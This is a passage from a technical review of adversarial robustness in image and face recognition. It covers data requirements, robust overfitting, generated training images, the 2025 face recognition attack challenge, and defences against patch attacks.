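where $c$ is a constant. No other method can do much better. When the noise is at its full strength of order $d^{1/4}$ and $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every learning method has an expected error of almost one half under attack, however much computing it uses.

For example, let $d$ be 37,632, the size of a small colour photograph of a face. Let every entry of $\theta^*$ be +1 or −1, and let $\sigma$ be 8. The averaging rule then has roughly these error rates:

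| Training examples | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.3% | 98% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Someone who knew $\theta^*$ exactly would make practically no errors at either budget, so a robust rule exists and the learner only lacks the data to find it. Under the formula, the number of examples needed quadruples when the budget doubles, and doubles when an image's height and width both double.

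Robustness needs more training data than accuracy because a single example gives very noisy weights. Each weight contains 1 unit of pattern and typically several units of noise. This noise hardly affects accuracy on ordinary new images, because it is unrelated to the noise in those images and the errors mostly cancel. The effects of an attacker's changes don't cancel, and the attacker can exploit even the weights that are mostly noise. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

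To cover every possible learning method, Schmidt and colleagues imagine an attacker who has the learner's training examples and uses them to estimate $\theta^*$ as well as possible. The attacker subtracts this estimate from every +1 image and adds it to every −1 image. Anyone who knows only the training examples can then no longer tell the categories apart. When examples are few and noisy, the best estimate is faint enough to fit within the budget. With more examples, it grows stronger and eventually exceeds the budget.

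### From the theorem to real images

The theorem describes how the data requirement grows, but it doesn't predict how many photographs a real system needs. In the example above, the formula behind the lower bound guarantees only that the error is at least about 6% after one example at ε = 0.5, although averaging fails every time. A better method might therefore need fewer than 22 examples.

Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why real images might be easier. The noise in real images may be much weaker than the theorem allows, or the learning method may start with some information about the pattern. Image networks have some of this information built in, since their layers detect the same local shapes everywhere in the picture.

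How much extra data robustness needs also depends on the type of image. In a second model, every entry is either +1 or −1. Rounding each entry back to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. This helps explain why defences did well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. Adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust training, but it made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Face photographs have many intermediate shades, so rounding is unlikely to help with them either.

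The biggest difference from face recognition is that the theorem's learner is tested on the same two categories it has learned, and nothing in the theorem corresponds to adding more people. Unseen people probably make robustness even harder to achieve, but the proof doesn't establish this.

Experiments with ordinary image classifiers fit the general prediction. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it resisted nearly every attack on the training images. On new images it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and 47% of the time with one. They also trained networks on parts of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Accuracy without an attack stopped improving after far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

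### Robust overfitting

Too little data can also make longer training harmful. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated a well-known experiment on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8 levels. After 100 passes through the data, they made the weight updates smaller, as is usual. Robust accuracy on new images soon reached 56.8%, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though robustness on the training images was still improving. They called this robust overfitting. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, and developers commonly train for as long as they can.

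The same thing happened on other collections of object images and digits:

| Dataset | Budget (levels) | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them regularly during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. With a smaller network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test images, close to the 53.3% they could have reached by using the test results to pick the best version.

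Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since plain PGD training, and applying it to PGD training changed the ranking of defences. TRADES had appeared clearly better than plain PGD training, with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, but it fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% in the same test, although they chose the stopping point using the test images.

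Other common remedies for overfitting did worse. Blanking out part of each training image gave 51.2% at the end of training, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and penalties on large weights gave 47.0% at best. Larger networks were more robust, but they overfitted too.

A face recognition developer would need to hold out photographs of people who are not in the training set. Robustness on new photographs of people in the training set could keep rising while robustness on strangers falls. Zhong and Deng may have avoided this problem by retraining their face models for at most three passes over the training data, but Rice and colleagues did not test faces.

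*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting was severe at the larger budgets and mild at 2, which is consistent with larger budgets needing more data. The paper tries to explain this through features that several categories share. If that is right, the effect could matter a great deal for faces, because an open-set recogniser depends on features that are useful for many people.

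*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) derives a related result theoretically for a two-layer version of the transformer, a network design now common in image recognition. Fitting the training data perfectly is not always harmful, since the network can do so under attack and still be robust on new images if the perturbation is small enough relative to the strength of the signal in the images. This no longer holds once the perturbation exceeds a certain size.

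*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the usual training objective, in which the attacker tries to increase the same loss that the defender tries to reduce. It gives the attacker a separate objective, based on the margin by which the network gets the answer right or wrong. The paper reports that this eliminates robust overfitting in its experiments, though elsewhere it uses the weaker word "mitigates". If the result holds more widely, the shortage of data is only part of the cause. However, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes adding generated images as arguably the most effective remedy so far.

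### Unlabelled and generated images

Extra images can help even without labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into the ordinary error on clean images and how often a perturbation changes the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Measuring the second part needs no labels. In the paper's theory, robustness needs almost as few labelled examples as accuracy when there are enough unlabelled images.

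Rice and colleagues tested this idea by adding 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled automatically. Together with early stopping, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.1% to 59.8%. It was the only method they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone.

The same approach should suit faces, since a developer can penalise the distance between the embeddings $f(x+\eta)$ and $f(x)$ without knowing who is in the photograph. The penalty isn't enough on its own, because a network that gave every face the same embedding would reduce it to zero but couldn't tell people apart. Training still needs labelled photographs so that the network learns to give different people different embeddings.

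Generated images don't even have to be collected. Huang and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 plus different numbers of images from a diffusion model. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
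| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The networks and the length of training also differ, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the generated images. But the diffusion model was trained without extra real images, so the original 50,000 photographs evidently contained information about robustness that ordinary adversarial training had not used. Huang and colleagues extracted a little more by also training the classifier to imitate the diffusion model's internal features. Without any generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%.

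Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this could go. They trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and $B$ and $E$ get smaller as the quality of the generated images improves. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but $E$ remains however large both become.

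Their best network trained on 500 million images and reached a robust accuracy of 73.7%. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack made the image itself ambiguous. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team, and the AI model GPT-4, reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best network and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8 levels may blur the difference between a cat and a dog more easily than the difference between two faces in images 112 pixels wide. Nobody in these studies checked this for faces.

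In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on the worst generated images gained less from each increase in quantity. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the main reason generated images work, since they are easier to classify than real ones. More real data doesn't always help either. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which extra training data made robust models less accurate on unperturbed images, at least for a while. It also cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in accuracy between robust and ordinary models. More data may also have hurt Zhong and Deng's face model, which became easier to fool with impersonation attacks when they used the largest dataset, although they also changed the margin.

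### Pretraining on faces

Another way to reduce the data needed is to start from a network that is already robust. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) does this for object images and trains only on unperturbed images of the new categories. When data were limited, this gave better robustness and clean accuracy than adversarial training on the new categories.

Karim, Khalid and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Face Recognition Systems*, tried a related approach on CelebA. They kept only people with more than one photograph, which left 8,156 items for training and 980 for validation. These items are probably people rather than images, since CelebA averages 20 photographs per person and this filter would not remove 95% of its images.

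Their network first learned from faces without names. For each photograph, the software made an altered copy by cropping or recolouring it, then perturbed the copy with a seven-step PGD attack and a budget of 8 levels. The network had to recognise that the two belonged together. For a pair with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}},$$

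where sim is a similarity score such as the cosine and $\tau$ is a fixed scale. The loss falls when the pair moves together and every other photograph in the batch moves away. After 500 passes of this pretraining, Karim and colleagues used names for the first time and trained for 50 passes with adversarial triplets.

The resulting network was about as robust as one trained on adversarial triplets for 250 passes. Pretraining cut the training that used names to a fifth but more than doubled the total number of passes. The loss had begun to settle after about 150 passes, so a shorter run might have worked as well.

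When Karim and colleagues also used some names during pretraining, accuracy was "roughly 30% higher" than with either alternative. Names may have helped so much because, without them, the loss pushes apart two photographs of the same person whenever they appear in the same batch.

These figures are weak evidence about a real face recogniser. The adversarially trained networks scored higher under attack than on unaltered photographs. Karim and colleagues explain that an attacked pair could be a photograph and a perturbed copy of it, whereas an unaltered pair showed one person in two different photographs. Matching a photograph to its own copy is much easier than recognising a traveller from an old passport picture. The researchers also left stronger attacks, and kinds of attack absent from training, for future work.

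### Synthetic faces

Generated faces could in principle relieve a shortage of people or of photographs per person. Suri, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis*, increased the number of photographs by adding 20 generated images to 20 real ones for each person in CASIA-WebFace. The generator varies features such as pose, lighting and expression, and feedback from several recognition models steers it towards images that are harder for those models to recognise.

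The table shows clean accuracy for networks trained from scratch. CFP-FP compares frontal photographs with profiles, and AgeDB compares photographs taken at different ages.

| Training photographs | Number | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 211,500 | 98.9% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Synthetic | 211,500 | 98.0% | 87.1% | 88.0% |
| Half real, half synthetic | 423,000 | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.7% |

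Adding the synthetic photographs doubled the training set but slightly lowered accuracy on five of the six public benchmarks. It raised the share of correct top matches on Suri and colleagues' own test set of real photographs from 94.5% to 99.2%, but the public benchmarks are probably the better guide to how the network would handle new people.

Suri and colleagues use adversarial methods to find useful training examples and state that resisting malicious perturbations is not their aim. Their study doesn't measure robustness to attacks, so it doesn't show whether generated images bring the large gains for faces that they bring on CIFAR-10. A developer could test this by adversarially training one network on the real set and another on the mixed set, then attacking both with photographs of people absent from training.

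### Perturbing only part of the data

Some experiments seem to contradict the idea that robustness needs more data. In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing all Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) divided the training images into two groups and perturbed only one, which began with a single category and gradually gained more. They found that robustness spread to categories that had not been perturbed in training. How well it spread depended on the difficulty of the perturbed examples, and giving those examples more weight in the loss improved the result.

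Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, used a quick test to choose which images to perturb. They added random noise and a few lines to each image and selected those whose predicted class changed, about 30% to 40%. They used adversarial training on these images in every third step and ordinary training in the others. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4 levels, this cut training time from 49.7 to 25.1 hours and lowered robust accuracy only from 86.1% to 85.5%.

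Those accuracies are suspiciously high. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, plain adversarial training on a similar network gave 78.6% at a budget of only 2 levels. Gupta and Narayan trained with single-step FGSM and don't specify which attack they tested with. If it was also FGSM, a stronger attack might have shown a much larger difference between perturbing all the images and perturbing some of them.

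Even if their results hold, both studies reduced computing time, not the number of training images. Their networks still learned from every training image, most of them unperturbed, so the results are compatible with the theorem. The finding by Losch and colleagues is encouraging for face recognition, because their network became robust even on categories whose images were not perturbed during training. But that network had seen clean images of those categories, whereas a face recognition network has seen no images of a new traveller.

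## What happened when defences were trained on a restricted set of faces?

The CIFAR-10 experiments show how a shortage of data affects object classifiers. A 2025 competition came closer to testing the effect on face recognisers. Its organisers gave every team the same modest set of faces and examples of ten kinds of attack, and kept the test photographs and test attacks secret.

### The 2025 challenge

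Youverse, a Portuguese authentication company, ran the competition with the University of Coimbra for the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). The organisers released the data on 17 March 2025 and expected results in June, according to Biometric Update's *IJCB's facial recognition adversarial attack challenge kicks off* (2025). Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* that they received ten requests for the data and selected the top five teams for publication.

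Teams could enter two tracks. In the resilience track, they built recognition systems that had to keep matching faces correctly under attack. In the detection track, they built classifiers that labelled each image as clean or attacked.

The training photographs came from LFW and a subset of CelebA. Tremoço and colleagues do not give the size of the final set, but the two full collections total about 216,000 images of 16,000 people. The clean part of the set therefore had less than half as many images as CASIA-WebFace.

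The organisers also supplied versions of these photographs attacked with the basic iterative and momentum methods, Carlini and Wagner's method, and seven others. Some of these resize the image at random or smooth the gradient so that the perturbation transfers better to other models. Others change only a few influential pixels, or search by trial and error without a gradient. The organisers computed the attacks on a single public ArcFace model and left that model out of the evaluation. The gradient-based attacks were therefore all transfer attacks, computed on a different model from the teams' own systems.

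The hidden test used four attacks:

| Attack | What it does | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | Adds gradient-based noise in small patches | Yes |
| SI-FGSM | Combines gradients from several scaled-down copies of the image | No |
| Grid occlusion | Draws a grid of black lines over the face | No |
| Most significant bit (MSB) | Alters the leading binary digits of pixel values | No |

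Tremoço and colleagues describe all four attacks as unseen in one passage and three as unseen in another. Their lists of attacks support three. SI-FGSM is also closely related to several of the training attacks, so only grid occlusion and MSB were completely different from those used in training.

These two attacks are visible corruptions, not small perturbations. Computers usually store a brightness value as eight binary digits, and the leading digit is worth 128. Flipping it turns a value of 100 into 228, a change 16 times as large as the common limit of 8 levels. Neither attack needs a recognition model. Anyone willing to spoil the picture can always avoid a match, for example by submitting a black rectangle, so these attacks mainly test how much damage a system can tolerate.

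The test photographs were of good quality, similar to those in visa applications. They formed 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs. The organisers ran all four attacks for dodging, which gave 44,000 attacked pairs, and used PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM for 220,000 impersonation attempts. They had enough different-person pairs to measure performance at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which NIST suggests for phones, but the published results use the equal error rate.

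### How the winner scored 0.5123

Tremoço and colleagues ranked the recognition systems by a Robustness Score:

$$(1-\text{equal error rate})\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

The winning entry, from Team-Roma, had an equal error rate of 25.93% under attack and an attack success rate of 30.84%. Its score was therefore

$$(1-0.2593)\times(1-0.3084)=0.7407\times 0.6916=0.5123.$$

A system that guessed at random on every pair would have an equal error rate and an attack success rate of about 50% each, and would score 0.25. Gradient Ascent's two entries scored 0.4239 and 0.4193. SaeidUCC's entry scored 0.2393, slightly worse than random guessing.

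Team-Roma blurred each photograph and passed it to a FaceNet model. Gradient Ascent cleaned the photograph with an image restoration network, then used a residual network to recognise the face. SaeidUCC used PGD adversarial training on a Siamese network, which passes both photographs through the same layers and compares the outputs. The table gives the results for each attack, using the better of Gradient Ascent's two entries.

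| Attack | Team-Roma (blur) | Gradient Ascent (restoration) | SaeidUCC (adversarial training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 4.1 / – | – / 12.9 / – | – / 39.2 / – |
| Grid occlusion, dodging | 71.1 / 24.2 / 21.9 | 73.2 / 30.1 / 18.8 | 53.8 / 42.8 / 26.4 |
| MSB, dodging | 81.8 / 22.9 / 14.1 | 99.9 / 50.7 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 55.5 / 2.2 |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.6 / 11.7 / 52.4 | 27.6 / 16.7 / 60.4 | 41.2 / 39.7 / 35.5 |
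| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.0 / 6.5 / 80.5 | 20.8 / 15.0 / 67.3 | 41.3 / 39.8 / 35.4 |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8 / 7.1 / 74.5 | 13.9 / 13.0 / 74.9 | 46.8 / 41.1 / 31.3 |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1 / 4.5 / 89.7 | 10.9 / 12.5 / 78.0 | 47.1 / 41.2 / 31.2 |

*Attack success rate / equal error rate / Robustness Score, all in per cent.*

Team-Roma's overall equal error rate, 25.9%, is higher than its rate for any single attack. This is probably because the overall figure combines dodging and impersonation, and no single threshold works well for both.

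The two error measures can also diverge for the same attack. MSB stopped Team-Roma's system from matching 81.8% of same-person pairs, yet the equal error rate was 22.9%. The attack evidently lowered most similarity scores but still left most same-person pairs scoring higher than different-person pairs. A looser threshold would therefore have recovered many of the matches, but an operator can't reset the threshold for each attack. No threshold would have helped Gradient Ascent's system, because its equal error rate was no better than guessing.

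### How much did the blur contribute?

Team-Roma's system scored 80% and 90% against SI-FGSM, but 22% against grid occlusion and 14% against MSB. Blurring fits this pattern because it averages out fine noise but turns a black line into a softer, dark one. If MSB changes one of nine neighbouring values by 128, their average still moves by about 14 levels.

Tremoço and colleagues call the blur "remarkably effective" against SI-FGSM impersonation. Some of that effect may come from the choice of model. The organisers computed the attacks on ArcFace, and in Li and Shao's tests only 30% of impersonation attempts transferred from ArcFace to FaceNet, even without a filter. Nobody entered Team-Roma's network without the blur, so the challenge results can't separate the effect of the blur from that of the model.

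Mahmoudifar measured the effect of blurring and other filters on a similar network, using attacks computed on the network itself. The test used the 400 pairs that the system classified correctly before the attack, with a perturbation budget of about 1.3 brightness levels.

| Filter | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 99.5% | 66.5% | 59.3% |
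| Gaussian blur | 99.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| Median filter | 99.8% | 59.3% | 50.8% |
| Reduction to 4 bits per colour | 99.0% | 58.3% | 51.8% |

Blurring raised accuracy under PGD by 21.5 percentage points but still left the system wrong on 44.5% of pairs. Mahmoudifar computed the attacks without the filters, so an attacker who knew about the blur would probably do better. In the challenge, SI-FGSM succeeded only 6% to 14% of the time against Team-Roma's blurred FaceNet. The mismatch between ArcFace and FaceNet probably accounts for much of that protection, but an exact comparison isn't possible because Tremoço and colleagues don't state their perturbation budgets.

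Mahmoudifar did not retrain the recognition network, so these results concern filtering alone. The 76 test people came from a 500-person subset of VGGFace2, the dataset used to pretrain the network. VGGFace2's official test set also has 500 people, so the 76 were probably new to the network, though Mahmoudifar does not confirm this.

Gradient Ascent's restoration step may have worked better than its lower overall score suggests. Tremoço and colleagues suspect that the step left some of the adversarial pattern in the image, but the system already had an equal error rate of 12.9% without an attack, compared with 4.1% for Team-Roma's. SI-FGSM dodging attacks raised both rates by just over 2 percentage points. PI-FGSM dodging attacks raised Gradient Ascent's rate by 3.8 points and Team-Roma's by 7.6. Gradient Ascent's system therefore resisted these perturbations at least as well as Team-Roma's,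 and its main weakness was ordinary face recognition.

The results also only partly support the organisers' conclusion that dodging is easier than impersonation. The organisers ran the two visible corruptions only as dodging attacks, which lowers the systems' average score against dodging. On the two attacks used for both goals, Team-Roma's and Gradient Ascent's systems resisted impersonation better, but SaeidUCC's resisted dodging slightly better.

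Biometric Update's *Youverse run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low tech attacks* (2025) reported that grid occlusion and bit manipulation consistently defeated biometric systems. The systems, which were competition entries, failed to match people to their own damaged photographs. The challenge did not test whether either method could get someone into another person's account.

### The rule on training data

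Tremoço and colleagues write that all models "were trained solely on the data provided". But they also report that Team-Roma pretrained its FaceNet on CASIA-WebFace, which was not part of that data and is more than twice as large.

Tremoço and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The rule may have applied only to the final stage of training, or only to the attacked images. They also don't say whether Gradient Ascent and SaeidUCC started from pretrained networks, so the resilience ranking can't show which defence makes the best use of a small set of faces.

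Pretraining probably helped Team-Roma a great deal. Tremoço and colleagues attribute much of the team's success to its low error rate on unaltered photographs. The result is only weak evidence that a network can learn robustness from a small collection of faces. It does support combining a simple filter with a network pretrained on a larger collection, which is useful because developers with few faces of their own can often download such a network.

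### The entry that used adversarial training

SaeidUCC's system had an equal error rate of 39.24% before any attack, not far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its low score is therefore not enough to judge adversarial training.

Adversarial training often reduces accuracy, but seldom by this much. Yang and colleagues' defended models, trained on CASIA-WebFace, were right on 85% to 91% of LFW pairs. SaeidUCC's equal error rate of 39% corresponds to about 61% accuracy. The test photographs differ, but those in the challenge were of good quality and should not have been much harder. SaeidUCC may have trained on too few faces, chosen poor training settings or had a bug in its code. Tremoço and colleagues say that adversarial training depends heavily on how developers implement it and how well the training attacks match those in the test.

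The gradient-based attacks hardly changed the system's performance, raising its equal error rate from 39.2% to between 39.7% and 41.2%. This may not indicate robustness, because a network that barely distinguishes people has few correct decisions for an attacker to overturn. For the same reason, its score of 26.4% on grid occlusion, the best of any entry, means little, since random guessing would have scored about 25%.

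A fair test of adversarial training would compare the same Siamese network with and without it, after checking that both versions recognised unaltered faces reasonably well. The challenge did not include such a pair.

### Detecting the attacks

The detection track gave much better results. In the table, the area under the curve is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

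| Entry | Attacked images missed | Clean images flagged | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

BioLab-0 won with a small network that first learned to tell the ten training attacks apart. It judged a new image by adding up the scores for all ten, so it could flag an unfamiliar attack that resembled several familiar ones. BioLab-1 used the same design with a different amount of training and a different threshold. It caught negligibly more attacks than BioLab-0 but flagged almost five times as many clean images. SaeidUCC's detector labelled every image as clean.

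Team-Roma's detector used several versions of each image, including greyscale and JPEG-compressed copies. It raised the fewest false alarms of the working detectors but missed far more attacks. Against grid occlusion, its area under the curve fell to 0.773. BioLab's and Polish Samurai's detectors stayed above 0.93 on that attack, and the best detectors were almost perfect on most other attacks.

Grid occlusion can't explain all of Team-Roma's misses, although Tremoço and colleagues attribute them to it. If the overall area of 0.9888 pools all the images, grid occlusion made up at most about 5% of the attacked ones, since a larger share would have lowered the area further. The detector missed 8.7% of attacked images, so even if it missed every grid-occluded image, more than two-fifths of its misses must have been other attacks.

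The detectors' success against SI-FGSM shows only limited generalisation. The organisers computed that attack on the same ArcFace model as the training attacks, using a related method, so it probably left similar traces. The detectors' success against MSB is more surprising because no training attack worked that way, though a change of up to 128 levels should be easy to spot. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that detectors can overfit to the attacks in their training data, and Team-Roma's result on grid occlusion is consistent with that.

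A detector could protect a recognition system from the attack that damaged it most. MSB almost completely defeated Gradient Ascent's system, but the best detectors caught nearly all the altered images. Tremoço and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. But false alarms would limit the benefit. If one in every 10,000 images were an attack, BioLab-0 would flag about 350 clean images for each attack it caught, and Team-Roma's detector would flag about 47. No one in the challenge tried to fool the detectors themselves, because the organisers had prepared the attacks in advance.

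Detectors may need training photographs of only a few people. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained one on pictures of 25 people, both unaltered and altered with the privacy tools Fawkes and LowKey. When the same tools were used on pictures of 20 other people, the detector identified the altered ones very reliably, even when the changes were small. So few people may have been enough because a detector can recognise a tool's typical noise without learning to tell faces apart.

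*Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) describes a detector trained without attack images. It learns from real faces and artificially disturbed copies of them, and looks for abnormal colours in small areas. In tests on LFW and CelebA-HQ, it generalised to eight gradient-based attacks and two that used image-generating networks. Those tests did not include visible corruptions such as a grid.

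### Smaller studies

Three smaller studies trained defended recognition networks on public face datasets. Zhang used only LFW in *Research on Attack and Defence of Face Recognition Based on Adversarial Learning* (2025). Mchechesi trained on CASIA-WebFace and tested on LFW in *Metric Learning Versus Classification for Facial Recognition Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2023), written for a master's degree at the University of the Witwatersrand. Karim and colleagues used a reduced version of CelebA.

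| Study | Training data | Attack on defended models | New people in the test? | Attack recomputed on the defended model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Part of LFW, number of people not stated | Probably FGSM, budget not stated | No | No |
| Mchechesi | CASIA-WebFace, 500,000 images of 10,575 people | Six methods; 1 to 4 levels for the five with a fixed budget | Unclear | Not stated |
| Karim and colleagues | 8,156 CelebA items, probably people | PGD, 8 levels | Probably | Not stated |

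Zhang trained VGG16, an older image classifier, to name the people in LFW photographs. After one pass through the data, the network correctly identified the person in 58% of the training photographs. Most people in LFW have only one photograph, so Zhang probably used a small group of people who have many. The test photographs showed the same people as the training set, so the study can't show whether the defence works for people the network wasn't trained on.

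Without a defence, FGSM lowered accuracy from 98.33% to 42.00% with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels. Raising the budget to 77 levels lowered it only to 39.00%. A multi-step attack would probably have done more damage. Accuracy may also have levelled off because LFW contains 530 photographs of George W. Bush, the most common person in the data. A network that labelled every face as Bush would still be right whenever he appeared.

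Zhang then tested the defences on attacked images that had already fooled the network, so accuracy without a defence was 0%. Preprocessing raised it to 9%. Adversarial training raised it to 18% with 100 perturbed images, 26% with 500 and 23% with 1,000. If the network trained with 500 still recognised all the attacked images that had not fooled the original network, accuracy across all attacked images would rise from about 39% to 55%.

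Zhang concludes that more adversarial examples help up to a point. The gain from 100 to 500 examples may be real, but the drop at 1,000 could easily be chance. If the test used 100 images, which would fit the whole-number percentages, the drop from 26% to 23% is only three photographs. Zhang does not report accuracy on unaltered photographs after adversarial training. The attacked images came from the undefended network, so the results are also weak evidence of how well the defended network would resist new perturbations computed against it.

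Mchechesi's broader study compared four network designs, each with four loss functions, and found that pretrained networks gave the best results. The networks overfitted when trained on smaller collections, including CelebFaces, but not when trained on CASIA-WebFace. The most accurate model, a ResNet-50 with triplet loss, correctly identified 99.96% of unaltered test faces.

Mchechesi used 50 images for the attacks and reported the networks' average confidence in their answers rather than their accuracy. The next table shows results for that ResNet-50. Distillation trains a second network to copy the first one's output probabilities, and feature squeezing reduces colour depth and smooths the image.

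| Defence | FGSM, 1.8 levels | PGD, 4 levels | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9%, wrong | 33.4%, wrong | 57.4%, wrong |
| Distillation | 90.0%, right | 85.0%, right | 17.2%, wrong |
| Feature squeezing | 30.9%, wrong | 15.1%, wrong | 25.2%, wrong |
| Adversarial training | 90.3%, right | 87.3%, right | 17.0%, wrong |
| MagNet | 90.3%, right | 90.3%, right | 15.2%, wrong |

*Average confidence, and whether the answer was right.*

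Three of the four defences appeared to stop FGSM and PGD completely, but none appeared to stop Carlini and Wagner's method. Mchechesi counts low confidence in a wrong answer as a partial success. Low confidence could help an operator who rejects uncertain matches, but the network still identifies the wrong person.

Several details make these results hard to trust. PGD fooled all sixteen undefended models at a budget of 4 levels and none at 77. Any image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the attack was probably not working properly. Under FGSM, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had exactly the same average confidence, 90.34%, as the original network on unaltered photographs, although retraining would normally change that figure at least slightly. All sixteen rows of results for feature squeezing against FGSM also match those for undefended models under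 a different attack, which suggests a mix-up in the tables.

It is also unclear which faces Mchechesi used to test the defences, because the thesis names LFW as the test collection but lists only CASIA-WebFace for the defence experiments. The attacked images had fooled all the undefended models, and Mchechesi does not say whether the attacks were rerun after each defence was added. The safest finding is that Carlini and Wagner's method defeated every defence.

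Karim and colleagues came closest to adversarially training networks on a small set of faces and testing them on new ones, since their validation set probably shows people who were absent from training. Their networks did considerably better than an ordinary FaceNet under attack and only slightly worse on unaltered photographs.

Pairing photographs with their own perturbed copies probably inflated the robust accuracy. Karim and colleagues also don't say which network they used to perturb the test photographs. Their code is public, so another team could repeat the test with two different photographs in every pair and perturbations computed on the defended network.

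## Does protection extend to kinds of attack absent from training?

Adversarial training prepares a network for a particular set of changes, usually shifts of up to 8 brightness levels in any pixel (an ℓ∞ limit). Such a network resists ℓ2 attacks less well than ℓ∞ attacks, even though both make faint changes. An attacker who accepts visible changes can also, for example, wear a printed pattern, edit the apparent age of a face, or submit a newly generated face.

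### Patterns worn on the face

An attacker can compute a pattern for a worn object with the same gradient methods used to compute faint noise. The altered image is $x+M\delta$, where $M$ is 1 inside the object's outline and 0 elsewhere. There, inside the outline, $\delta$ can change a pixel value by up to the full 255 levels.

Defence against occlusion attacks (DOA), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies adversarial training to patches of this kind. For each training photograph, the software picks a promising position for a rectangle from a set of candidates and fills the rectangle with a pattern that raises the loss. The network then learns to identify the person despite the rectangle. Wu and colleagues hoped that a network trained this way would also cope with other objects on the face.

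Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, tested whether protection extends to kinds of attack absent from training. They used five face models retrained to recognise 100 people, with 150 training photographs and one test photograph of each person. The dodging attacks simulated patterned spectacle frames, stickers on the forehead and cheeks, and a face mask with a grid of coloured blocks. Each attack fooled every undefended model at least 94% of the time when the attacker had full access to the model.

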